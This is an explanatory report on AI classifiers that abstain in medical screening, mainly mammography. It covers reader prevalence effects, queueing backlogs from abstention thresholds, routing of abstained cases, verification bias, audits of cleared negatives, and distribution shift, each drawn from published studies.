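Radiologists can also abstain. In BI-RADS, the standard scoring system for mammograms, category 0 means that the assessment is incomplete, and category 3 means that a finding is probably benign but should be checked again within months. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026) treated both categories as "uncertain" and compared several rules for combining a radiologist's assessment with the software's. Four Iranian radiologists with two to five years of mammography experience each read 300 examinations, 60 of them with cancer. For each examination, they gave an opinion, saw the software's marks and risk score, and could then revise their opinion.

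| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 67.3% | 87.3% | 18.9% |
| Radiologist decides after seeing the software's answer | 70.5% | 86.5% | |
| Same, but the software decides uncertain cases | 70.5% | 91.1% | 15.9% |
| The more suspicious of the two opinions counts | 83.9% | 81.5% | 25.8% |
| Software alone | 80.6% | 75.4% | |

(The paper's abstract credits the specificity of 91.1% to the rule in the fourth row, but its main table and recall rates show that it belongs to the third.)

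Letting the software decide the uncertain cases reduced false alarms but did not change sensitivity. Sensitivity rose a lot only when the software could also overrule radiologists who were sure that a finding was benign. The radiologists were therefore missing some cancers while confident, and a rule that uses the software only when they feel unsure would leave most of those cancers undetected.

The apparent benefit also depends on how the researchers counted uncertain readings. The table uses the method more favorable to the radiologists. With the other method, their unaided sensitivity was 54.8%, and letting the software decide the uncertain cases seems to add almost 16 percentage points instead of 3.

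In this study the human abstains and the software decides, so the study can't show how well people read the cases on which software abstains. The researchers also calculated the results for the last two combination rules from recorded opinions, as in the simulations described above. The readers were few and fairly inexperienced. The researchers had removed examinations that experts scored as BI-RADS 3, so the set contained fewer borderline cases than a real reading list. Ahmadinejad and colleagues recommend the "more suspicious" rule where recalls are inexpensive and missed cancers have serious consequences, and the "uncertain cases" rule where recalls are expensive.

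### When nearly everyone on the list is healthy

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, a pattern known as the prevalence effect. North American screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In the Iranian study, by contrast, one examination in five showed cancer. Half did in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a Swedish study of how radiologists respond to a high frequency of cancer.

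Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of examinations with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that an inserted case was out of place. Later, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing it was a study.

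The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, 7 were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other 8 was found by at least one. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. These results fit the usual explanation that people who rarely see a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner.

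Other differences between a clinic and a laboratory could explain part of the gap. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation doesn't explain it, since radiologists should try harder when they think a patient is involved. Interruptions and time pressure seem harder to rule out. Even so, a programme that takes h from a laboratory test with many cancers is likely to overestimate it. In the worked example, system sensitivity would fall from 93% to 86% if reader sensitivity were 70% rather than 88%.

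Abstention can change how common disease is among the cases clinicians read. In the Norwegian mammograms, leaving scores of 1–7 unread would have raised the share of examinations with a screen-detected cancer from 0.7% to 2.3%. In theory this should help the readers, but probably not much, because laboratory studies find the prevalence effect when targets make up 10% of the images or fewer, and 2.3% is still far below that. Designs that also let the software flag the obvious cancers leave radiologists with the less obvious ones, and may not raise the frequency of cancer at all, as in the Dutch simulation.

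Some abstention rules concentrate disease much more. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on chest X-rays, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as the rare condition. When the software abstained on about 10% of the images, those included between 38% and 48% of all the images with pneumothorax. Pneumothorax was therefore about four to five times as common among the images left to the reader as among all the images.

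Pesenti and colleagues then studied how a lopsided list affects people, and found the opposite of the prevalence effect. They asked 226 people recruited online to sort 150 photographs of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". People recognized 79% of the smooth galaxies when 10% of the galaxies were smooth, 72% when half were, and 62% when 90% were. This was probably because people expected a more even mixture. After a long run of the same answer they began to doubt themselves, and the longer the run, the more often they were wrong when they switched.

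Radiologists know that cancer is rare, so they have less reason to expect an even mixture. If the effect did occur in screening, where nearly everyone on the list is healthy, it would cause false alarms rather than missed cancers. The researchers suggest telling readers that the list may be unevenly mixed. That might reassure readers who distrust a long run of normal images, but it could also make them search less carefully if the prevalence effect is the bigger problem. Another remedy, mentioned by Evans and colleagues, has worked in the laboratory. Readers see a short burst of images with many targets before they start on a list with few.

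## How can abstained cases reach experts without a backlog?

Readers can finish only so many abstained cases in a day, and the rest have to wait. The abstention thresholds determine how many cases readers receive, so moving a threshold also changes how much reading time a programme needs.

### How two percentage points can overload the readers

Suppose a service screens 300 people in an eight-hour day. Its readers have other work too, and finish 100 abstained cases a day, about one every five minutes. At an abstention rate of 30%, the classifier sends them 90 cases a day. They can keep up on average, but a queue still forms because cases sometimes arrive close together and some take a long time to read. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average number of unfinished cases:

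Unfinished cases = daily arrivals ÷ (daily capacity − daily arrivals)

| Abstention rate | Arrivals a day | Average unfinished cases | Average time until a reader finishes a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 1.5 | 12 minutes |
| 30% | 90 | 9 | 48 minutes |
| 32% | 96 | 24 | 2 hours |
| 33% | 99 | 99 | 1 working day |
| 34% | 102 | Grows by 2 a day | Grows without limit |

Raising the abstention rate from 30% to 32% adds only 6 cases a day but more than doubles the queue, because it cuts the readers' spare capacity from 10 cases a day to 4. Spare capacity also determines how quickly the service recovers from a disruption. If all the readers are away for one day, they need 9 working days to clear the extra 90 cases at 30%, and 24 working days to clear the extra 96 at 32%.

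At 34%, about 500 people are waiting after a year of 250 working days. A manager may not notice at first, because random variation changes the queue by about 14 cases from one day to the next, and the steady growth of 2 a day takes around ten weeks to stand out.

These figures assume that cases arrive independently and at the same average rate all day, that many readings are short and a few are very long, that all the readers work as one fast reader with a single list, and that no case leaves the list unread. If every reading took the same time, 30% abstention would leave about 5 unfinished cases instead of 9, and if four readers each had a quarter of the capacity, it would leave about 11. If a van delivered a day's images all at once, the queue would be longer than any of these. With any of these changes, the backlog would still grow without limit once more than 100 cases a day arrived,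 which here means an abstention rate above 33.3%.

### Saved readings and saved hours

The capacity of 100 cases a day depends on how long readers take on each abstained case. If they need 10% longer than planned, they finish only 91 a day, and the average queue at 30% abstention rises from 9 cases to 99.

Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, examined 438,484 readings of screening mammograms in Norway. The median reading took 25 seconds and the mean was 41 seconds, so a minority of cases took much longer. To avoid underestimating the work, the researchers assumed a full minute per reading. Even so, reading took up only 9% of the radiologists' working time at the country's 16 breast centres. Replacing one of the two readers with software for every mammogram would save 4.5% of their working time.

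Extra recalls could easily cancel that saving. Each recall takes a radiologist about an hour, and the software saves one minute per woman screened, so one extra recall for every 60 women screened would use up all the time saved. That would raise the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9%. Hovda and colleagues calculate that a rise to 5.5% would add about 4.6 person-years of work across Norway, compared with 3.3 saved.

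Software that replaces a reader on all mammograms takes over easy and hard cases alike. A classifier that abstains takes over only the easy ones, which probably take less time to read. Suppose a screening service has 210 easy cases a day that take 30 seconds each and 90 hard ones that take 90 seconds each, for a total of four hours of reading. If the classifier handles the easy cases and abstains on the hard ones, it takes over 70% of the cases but only 44% of the reading time. A manager who cut reading time by 70% would leave the readers 72 minutes a day, enough for 48 of the 90 abstained cases.

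Hovda and colleagues expect high-risk cases to take longer but did not measure them separately. Scotland's GEMINI study timed one kind of extra work that software creates. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women whose mammograms went through ordinary double reading and, separately, through a commercial program. The program recommended recall in 1,345 cases where the readers did not. Two or three senior readers then reviewed these cases with the program's marks on the image, while a colleague timed them with a stopwatch.

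| Time for the extra review | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 (0.8%) | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 (5.3%) | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 (16.7%) | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 (31.3%) | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 (50.0%) | 0 |

Nine in ten reviews took a minute or less, about as long as an ordinary reading at that centre. The senior readers could often dismiss a flagged finding quickly because an earlier mammogram showed the same thing. Abstained cases may well take longer, because the software has not marked anything for a reader to check and dismiss. The reviews took each senior reader roughly 12 hours in total. The 55 recalls that followed would have taken 55 hours at the Norwegian rate of an hour each.

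The study also simulated using the program in place of the second reader whenever its result agrees with the first reader's decision not to recall. Combined with the extra reviews, this would cut the number of readings by 31% if one senior reader did each review, by 25% with two and by 19% with three. These percentages are based on the number of readings, so the reduction in hours could be smaller.

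### A route for every abstained case

A programme can keep abstentions moving with a few rules about where each case goes next.

1. The software records why it gave no answer: a poor image, a doubtful score or a technical fault.
2. If the image is poor, staff retake it before the person leaves.
3. Cases with doubtful scores join a list with the highest scores at the top. A case that has waited longer than a fixed limit moves to the front.
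4. The hardest cases also go to a second reader.
5. A case that nobody has read stays open. No deadline, fault or full list can turn it into a negative result.
6. A named member of staff is responsible for each open case until the person has a final result.

Separating abstentions caused by poor images from those caused by uncertain scores shortens the queue, because readers no longer open images they can't read. It also prevents missed disease, since a retake at the same visit, as in eye screening, does not depend on the person coming back. The quality check therefore has to run within minutes, because if a reader finds the blur a week later, the person has to be invited again.

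### What priority does to low scores

Reading high-scoring cases first does not give readers more time, so every minute cut from one person's wait is added to someone else's. The table shows the average wait before a reader opens a case, assuming that one in five abstained cases has a high score.

| Abstention rate | First come, first served | High scores, with priority | Low scores, with priority |
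|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43 minutes | 5 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 32% | 1.9 hours | 6 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 34% | Grows without limit | 6 minutes | Grows without limit |

The overload at 34% barely delays high-score cases, because the whole backlog consists of low-score cases. A manager who checks only how fast urgent cases move will think the service is keeping up.

Some of the people at the back of the list have the disease. In the earlier bell-curve example with a narrow band, the classifier abstained on 18 diseased people. Sorting by score would put 12 of them among the first 632 cases and 6 among the last 1,167. This order is good because most of the diseased people come early, but a service that stopped after the first 632 cases would miss a third of them.

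*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated about a million chest X-rays with arrival and reporting times from a Hamburg hospital. The software moved X-rays with urgent findings up the list. For a collapsed lung, the most urgent finding, the average time to a report fell from 80 minutes to 36. The longest time rose from 890 minutes to 1,178, because the software missed some collapsed lungs and put those X-rays at the back of the list. The average for normal X-rays rose from 80 minutes to 114.

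A more sensitive setting, which missed 5% of collapsed lungs instead of 18%, raised the longest time further, to 1,293 minutes, presumably because the additional false alarms went ahead of the cases that the software still missed. Setting a maximum wait brought the longest time down to 979 minutes and added only 3 minutes to the average.

The simulated hospital cleared its list once a day, so it never had a lasting backlog. In an overloaded service, almost every case would reach the maximum wait and move to the front, and the list would go back to first come, first served. The share of cases that reach the limit is therefore a useful early warning of overload. A few hours' delay makes little difference for a mammogram, and a limit of several days would probably be enough.

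Giving some cases priority can also harm patients whose disease the software does not look for. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) warns that this can happen when several programs each move their own condition up a shared list, and notes that nobody had yet measured the delay for other patients. The size of the effect varies between departments, and an earlier model, *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), calculates it from the frequency of the disease, the arrival rate, the number and speed of radiologists, and the software's sensitivity and specificity.

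### Second readers and unread cases

In the worked example with 3,000 abstentions, a second reader who found half of the disease cases the first reader missed would raise system sensitivity from 92% to 95%. But second readings take up the same limited hours as first readings. In the service with 30% abstention, giving one in ten abstained cases a second reading raises the load from 90 readings a day to 99, and the average queue from 9 to 99. The service has to find the extra time before it introduces second readings.

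The programme also has to decide which cases count as hardest. Reading time would be a poor guide, since 7 of the 11 additional cancers in GEMINI came from reviews of a minute or less. Relying on the first reader's doubt would also miss some cancers, because radiologists sometimes overlook a cancer while feeling sure. It may be better to send a case to a second reader when the first reader calls it negative but the classifier gave it a high score. The programme can use the score to choose these cases without showing it to either reader.

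GEMINI also shows how a case can go missing before it reaches the abstention step. Because of an old coding error, a computer session timed out after 30 minutes without activity, and the images of 4,992 women (29%) never reached the software. Nobody was harmed, because two people read every mammogram. If readers had seen only abstained cases, those women would not have been on any reader's list. A service would catch this by checking each day that the number of people screened equals the number with a final result plus the number of open cases.

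The program could not assess another 1,260 examinations (10.4%), which fell outside its intended use. These cases need a human reading as much as those with doubtful scores. In the service with 300 people a day, they would add about 30 cases to the readers' daily list, so a staffing plan based only on doubtful scores would provide too few readers from the start.

A programme could also recall everyone who has waited too long for a reading. This would be safe for people with the disease, but it would take an hour of a radiologist's time per person instead of about a minute.

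### Same-day reading in a safety-net hospital

In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested fast-track reading at a San Francisco safety-net hospital, which treats people whether or not they can pay. Ninety-two percent of its patients have public insurance or none. Radiologists there normally read screening mammograms after the women have gone home, so anyone with a suspicious result has to come back for diagnostic imaging and often again for a biopsy.

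Between December 2024 and June 2025, a free program called Mirai calculated 4,145 women's risk of breast cancer within a year, using only their mammograms. It flagged women whose score was above a threshold, which the researchers had set to select the top 10% because they thought the clinic could handle that many. It did not abstain or clear anyone. On one or two days a week, flagged women could have their mammogram read at once and any diagnostic imaging the same day. Of the 115 women flagged on those days, 100 took part. The 410 women flagged on other days had ordinary care and served as the comparison group.

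| Median time from the mammogram to: | Fast track | Ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 13 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| End of diagnostic imaging, if recalled | 1.3 hours | 35.5 days |
| Biopsy, if needed | 20 days | 59 days |

Most of the time saved came after the mammogram was read. Under ordinary care, half of the women already got their results within about three hours, but they then waited five weeks for the next appointment. Reading the mammogram sooner would have made little difference if the clinic had not also kept time open for diagnostic imaging.

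The threshold kept the numbers manageable. It flagged 12.7% of women, close to the plan, whereas in an earlier study cited in the paper the expected rate was 14% and the actual rate was 29%. Ninety-four of the 100 women had their mammogram read immediately. The other six went back to the ordinary list, which is a safe default because radiologists read their mammograms as usual. Of the 31 women recalled, 26 had diagnostic imaging the same day. Women the program had not flagged waited about as long on fast-track days as on other days.

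The program missed 8 of the 25 women with cancers found at screening, so some of the women who would have benefited most from the fast track waited in the ordinary queue. Radiologists recalled 31% of women in the fast-track group, compared with 21% of flagged women on other days. Chung and colleagues suggest that the fast-track group had more cancers and that radiologists recall more readily when they know a woman is at high risk and still in the building.

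These results come from one hospital and only 100 fast-tracked women, 6 of whom had cancer. The researchers chose the fast-track days based on a coordinator's availability, not at random, and followed the women for only three months or slightly longer, so they cannot tell whether faster diagnosis improved anyone's health. Still, the five-week gap is far too large for chance to explain.

Someone needs to stay responsible for each case after the radiologist recommends recall, or nobody will look for the women who don't return. When a technical fault delayed one woman's alert until the next morning, the coordinator contacted her then, and she came back for imaging the same day. One recalled woman in the fast-track group never returned, and across the whole study 58 of 532 recalled women (11%) did not complete diagnostic imaging.

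*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, covering 93,326 chest X-rays requested by English general practitioners. On randomly chosen days, software moved suspicious X-rays to the top of the reading list. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but patients still waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not change significantly. The researchers think the hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the earlier reports. These patients mostly had symptoms, but a screening programme with too few follow-up appointments would probably have the same problem.

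### When a full queue sends cases back to the software

The thresholds described so far stay the same however many cases are waiting. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) examines this problem on social media, where software removes some posts, keeps others and passes doubtful ones to people. With fixed thresholds, doubtful posts pile up on busy days, while on quiet days reviewers have spare time but aren't sent other posts that the software may have misjudged. The paper's method sends a post for review only if the expected harm of relying on the software is greater than the loss from delaying other posts, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, this did considerably better than rules that ignored the queue.

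*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) sets a separate limit on the number of cases each expert receives. Its system estimates how likely each expert is to be wrong about each case, then distributes the day's cases to minimize the expected cost of errors within those limits. The limits can change daily with the staff rota. On made-up bank account applications with nine simulated fraud analysts, the system reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

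*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026), whose examples include radiology, describes another method, which subtracts a penalty for scarce time, called a "shadow price", from the expected accuracy of each reader or program. The case goes to whichever has the highest resulting score. For example, if a radiologist has a 95% chance of being right about an image and a penalty of 3 points, the radiologist's score is 92, and the case goes to the radiologist over software with 90% accuracy and no penalty. If the radiologist has had too many cases and the penalty has risen to 6 points, the score falls to 89 and the software answers.

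In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model a queue of limited length and prove that the best rule refers cases less readily as the backlog changes the penalty for waiting. When the queue is full, no case can be referred and the software's answer stands even if it is little better than a guess, which is dangerous in screening. They tested their method on mathematics and medical exam questions, and assumed that the experts are always right.

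The earlier cost example shows how this could increase missed disease. With a perfect reader and a referral cost of 1, the classifier missed 10 of 100 diseased people. If a long queue raises that cost to 1.5, the classifier also clears people whose probability of disease is between 1% and 1.5%, and misses 13. Once the cost exceeds 1.96, it stops abstaining and misses 15 or 16. The queue then looks under control because people who would have waited for a reader get negative results instead, and whether the programme finds someone's cancer would depend partly on how busy the readers were that day.

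The software may also perform worst on the cases it would normally refer. Alves and colleagues point out that some methods train the classifier and the referral rule together and do not penalize the classifier for errors on cases it will pass on, so it learns to do well on the cases it keeps. If several readers are ill and the classifier has to handle the other cases too, it faces cases that its training neglected. Alves and colleagues therefore train the two parts separately.

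A screening programme can still use the backlog to decide who reads a case and in what order. On a busy day, it can also lower the upper threshold, which sends more people with high scores straight for further tests but causes more false alarms. The lower threshold should stay where the programme set it when deciding how much missed disease to accept. Unlike the queue in the model, a list of unread mammograms has no natural maximum length, so a long list doesn't force the programme to clear people.

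### More readers, fewer invitations or another test

When a service's abstention rate has reached 34%, its backlog will keep growing unless the service makes a change. The table compares three possible changes for the service that screens 300 people a day.

| Response | Abstained cases a day | Capacity | Average unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 | 100 | Grows by 2 a day |
| Add time for 10 more readings a day | 102 | 110 | 13 |
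| Screen 265 people a day instead of 300 | 90 | 100 | 9 |
| Retake poor images, with 23 successful retakes a day | 79 | 100 | 4 |

Adding readers is the most direct solution, and it does not delay anyone's screening. Ten more readings a day take 15 minutes at 90 seconds each. But readers are hard to find. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that, in the 2023 census of radiology staff, NHS spending on outsourced, additional in-house and temporary reporting reached a record £276 million. The extra readers also have to be good enough to pass the break-even point described earlier.

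Other health workers can sometimes do the reading. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, tested this with radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays. The radiographers reported each chest X-ray immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. As in San Francisco, patients also had quick access to the next test, so the result does not show what additional readers alone would achieve.

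Slowing invitations needs no new staff and leaves no unread cases, but it makes everyone wait, including people whose cases the classifier could have classified immediately. If the service normally invites people every three years, screening 265 a day instead of 300 lengthens the interval by almost five months. Some cancers will grow during that time or cause symptoms before the next screening. Slowing invitations makes sense for a few weeks, while a programme clears a backlog or replaces a reader, but doing so permanently reduces the benefit of screening.

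Repeating the test works well when poor images cause many of the abstentions. The figures in the last row of the table apply if poor images cause a third of abstentions and two-thirds of the retakes succeed. Retesting helps much less with doubtful scores, which may cause nearly all the abstentions in mammography. A second mammogram also exposes the woman to more radiation. Asking her to return in six months might settle the question, because a growing tumour becomes easier to see, but it would delay her treatment if she has cancer.

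## How can a programme find the cases it misses?

A programme can count the people waiting for a human reader, but not the people with disease whom the classifier confidently cleared, since they have already gone home with a normal result. Staff learn about these missed cases only by rechecking negative results or when the disease becomes apparent later.

### Why the figures look too good

Screening programmes usually give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, only to people with a positive result. This causes verification bias. As Stahlmann and colleagues explain, leaving the unverified people out of the calculation makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

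In the worked example with 3,000 abstentions, suppose readers review every abstained case and find 34 of the 40 diseased people among them. The classifier flags another 58, so the programme knows of 92 cases. It misses 8 more, 6 overlooked by the readers and 2 cleared by the classifier. None of these 8 people has a biopsy, so the programme's records show 92 cases found out of 92.

Researchers can correct for this if some people with negative results have the definitive test anyway. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 people who have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have the disease. Among the people with a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Applying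 these disease rates to all 500 people gives about 67 cases among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so the corrected sensitivity is 67 of 117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. Its result also depends on very few people. The corrected sensitivity would be 100% if none of the 40 had been diseased, 87% if 1 had been, and 77% if 2 had been. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases, and a single missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%.

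The effect is also large in real mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's software in five British screening services and followed 115,973 women for 39 months.

| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Share the software had flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At the screening itself | 876 | 91.3% |
| Before the next screening | 336 | 25.0% |
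| At the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

A study that stopped after the first row would report a sensitivity of 91.3% instead of 54.1%, although some of the later cancers may not have been present at screening.

### Rereading negatives at random

The obvious check is to have a person reread some of the negatives. In the worked example, 2 of the 6,842 people the classifier calls negative are diseased, or about 1 in 3,400. If auditors reread n negatives at random, then:

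Chance of including at least one miss = 1 − (1 − 1/3,421)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 10,250, which is more negatives than the example contains. (If the auditors drew only from these 6,842, of which exactly 2 are wrong, they would still have to reread about 5,300.)

The 6,842 cases include 2 misses, so an audit of 1,000 of them has roughly a one-in-four chance of including a miss. If the audit finds none, the estimate is 0, although that result would also be consistent with as many as 20 misses among all the cases. If it finds one, scaling up gives an estimate of 7.

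The rereader also has to recognize the disease. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that most American cervical laboratories claimed a sensitivity well above 95% after rereading their negative slides, while large blinded studies found it to be around 80%. In an earlier trial the paper cites, rereading caught only 30% of the abnormal slides that the first reader had missed, and none of those with more serious changes.

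Auditors can measure how often rereaders miss cases by mixing known cases into the list. According to *Technological advances*, a review of Welsh cervical screening, at least two laboratories there added positive slides to the negatives being reread. If rereaders find two-thirds of the planted cases, auditors can estimate the total number of real misses as one and a half times the number found. Renshaw and colleagues used a related method on 51,792 smears in Montreal. One person looked at each slide quickly before another read it in full, so the abnormal slides found in the full reading showed how often the quick look failed. The laboratory's corrected sensitivity was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight.

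### Rereading the likeliest misses

Auditors are more likely to find missed cases if they reread negatives with scores just below the lower threshold. In the bell-curve example with the narrow band, the classifier clears 7,753 people, about 4 of whom have the disease. The table shows what share of these missed cases would be among those reread.

| Negatives reread | Chosen at random | Highest scores first | Highest scores first, if the software doesn't respond to the lesion |
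|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | 51% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 26% | 75% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 39% | 88% | 39% |

Targeted rereading is about four times as productive as random rereading at first, but only for lesions that raise the score a little. For faint lesions that the classifier clears with full confidence, it does no better than random rereading. A programme that always rereads the 1,000 highest-scoring cleared cases has in effect lowered its threshold, and it still doesn't know what disease it misses at lower scores. It would learn more by sampling from the whole range of scores, with more cases near the threshold.

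A programme can also have a different reader choose which cases to review again. In the GEMINI study, extra reviews prompted by software found one cancer per 122 mammograms. De Vries and colleagues report that four of the 11 cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration. A second classifier from another developer could check the first one's negatives in the same way, but two classifiers trained on similar images may well overlook the same lesions.

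### Waiting for the disease to appear

Some missed cancers eventually cause symptoms and are diagnosed. A programme can find these by matching its list of negatives against a cancer registry, which records diagnoses wherever they are made. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023) did this for Polish cervical screening, looking for negative slides from the 42 months before a cancer diagnosis. Screening services' own databases are a poor substitute for a registry. An evaluation of Google's software found that they could be missing interval cancers, and added known cases to match national figures.

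Rereading negative tests finds far more missed cases when it starts from known cancers. *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives* describes a review of negative smears from women who later had cervical cancer. Reviewers could assess 59 of the smears and found 16 (27%) abnormal. They also reread 122 negative smears from women without cervical disease and found all of them negative.

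The drawback is the delay, during which a classifier could go through several versions. Of 476 British interval cancers in *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics*, only 16.5% came to light within a year of screening and nearly half took more than two years. Collecting and publishing the data adds to the delay. *Latest BreastScreen Australia performance indicator results*, from Australia's national health statistics agency (AIHW), reports interval cancers for women screened between 2018 and 2020.

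A registry shows that a woman had cancer after a negative result, but not whether anything was visible when she was screened. Someone has to review the old images to find that out. The English guidance *Breast screening* (2024) gives an expected rate of about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened. In 80% of them, the earlier mammogram shows no cancer. In 13% there are subtle signs that most readers would have missed, and in 7% most readers would have seen the cancer. Among 10,000 women, there would be about 30 interval cancers, of which about 2 would be clear errors.

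Hindsight affects these judgements. In the British group of 476, reviewers could see something on 59% of the earlier mammograms but rated only 5% suspicious. To limit the effect of hindsight, English services have at least two people look at the old mammogram independently before they see the one taken at diagnosis. Macios and colleagues added two control slides for each slide under review, so a reviewer couldn't assume every slide came from a woman with cancer.

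These categories describe what a human reader should have noticed, which is the wrong test for software. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examined 120 Norwegian interval cancers that software had given its highest score. In 37 of them (31%), the software had marked the right place but reviewers still saw no sign of cancer. A programme that uses abstention should first record whether the negative result came from the classifier, from a reader after an abstention, or from nobody. If it came from the classifier, the stored score shows whether a slightly lower threshold would have sent the case to a reader.

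Counting interval cancers also misses disease that causes no symptoms before the next screening. In the Google evaluation, the next round found more than twice as many cancers as had appeared between rounds. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* describes a Dutch review that also includes the earlier mammograms of women whose cancers were found at the next round. The next round is a weaker check on software, though, because the same program may miss the same faint lesion again.

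Even with complete follow-up, a programme checks positive and negative results differently. People with positive results have a biopsy, while the programme waits to see whether the others develop cancer. Stahlmann and colleagues call the resulting error differential verification bias. It can make the count of missed cancers too high, because a tumour that starts after the screening counts as missed, or too low, because a tumour that never causes trouble counts as healthy tissue.

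### New thresholds after two weeks

A programme can find some problems much sooner. After the retrospective study, Google's software ran on live images from 9,266 women at 12 London sites between November 2023 and February 2024. It classified every mammogram without abstaining, and the results didn't affect anyone's care. The researchers had used older images to set a threshold for each of the two services. After about two weeks they couldn't yet know which women had cancer, so they compared the software's recall rate with the first reader's.

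| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The target was a recall rate at most 2 percentage points above the first reader's. With the new threshold, the first service barely met this target, but the second service's recall rate was still more than 5 points above the first reader's.

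The problem was distribution shift, meaning that the new images and women differed from those used to set the thresholds. The old images dated from about 2016, and the services had since bought newer X-ray machines. In the retrospective data, the software recalled 10.9% of women photographed on one newer model and 6.3% on its predecessor. Human readers had also begun to recall fewer women, which widened the gap. The share of women with cancer also differed between the two periods. The software still ranked women with cancer above those without about equally well on old and new images, with an AUC of 0.98 on both. Its scores had moved relative to the threshold, so changing the threshold made sense. The researchers think the model may need retraining if the images change more.

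This shift was easy to notice because it produced too many recalls. A shift towards lower scores, like the one in the earlier camera example, would have been easier to overlook. The correction, a stricter threshold, can also miss more cancers, and the recall rate doesn't show this. With 73 cancers and three months of follow-up, the trial was too small to measure this effect.

GEMINI avoided part of the problem by pausing changes to the X-ray machines during the study. A routine programme can't pause them for long. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, which covered 498 British systems, found that image-processing versions, settings and radiation doses varied, and that software versions changed over time. It didn't measure the effect on any classifier. De Vries and colleagues suggest testing with realistic breast phantoms, objects that imitate breast tissue under X-rays. Staff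 could X-ray the same phantom before and after an upgrade and check whether the classifier's score changes.

### What the abstention rate can show

The abstention rate is available every day and needs no follow-up, so it is useful for detecting sudden changes. A rise at one site suggests a new camera, new staff or a different group of patients, while a rise at every site on the same day suggests a software update or a fault in the data link. Splitting the rate into poor images, doubtful scores and technical failures further narrows the possible causes.

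A stable rate is much less informative. In the bell-curve example with the narrow band, a change in image processing could make lesions fainter without changing how healthy tissue looks, and so lower the scores of diseased people by half a standard deviation.

| Per 10,000 people screened | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 18.0% | 18.1% |
| Diseased people called positive | 78 | 61 |
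| Diseased people among the abstained cases | 18 | 29 |
| Confident misses | 4 | 10 |

The number of confident misses more than doubles, but the abstention rate hardly changes because healthy people make up nearly all the abstentions. The only early warning is in the third row, where the share of known disease that comes from abstained cases rises from 19% to 32%, if readers find all the disease in those cases. Data on 10,000 people are just about enough to distinguish that rise from chance.

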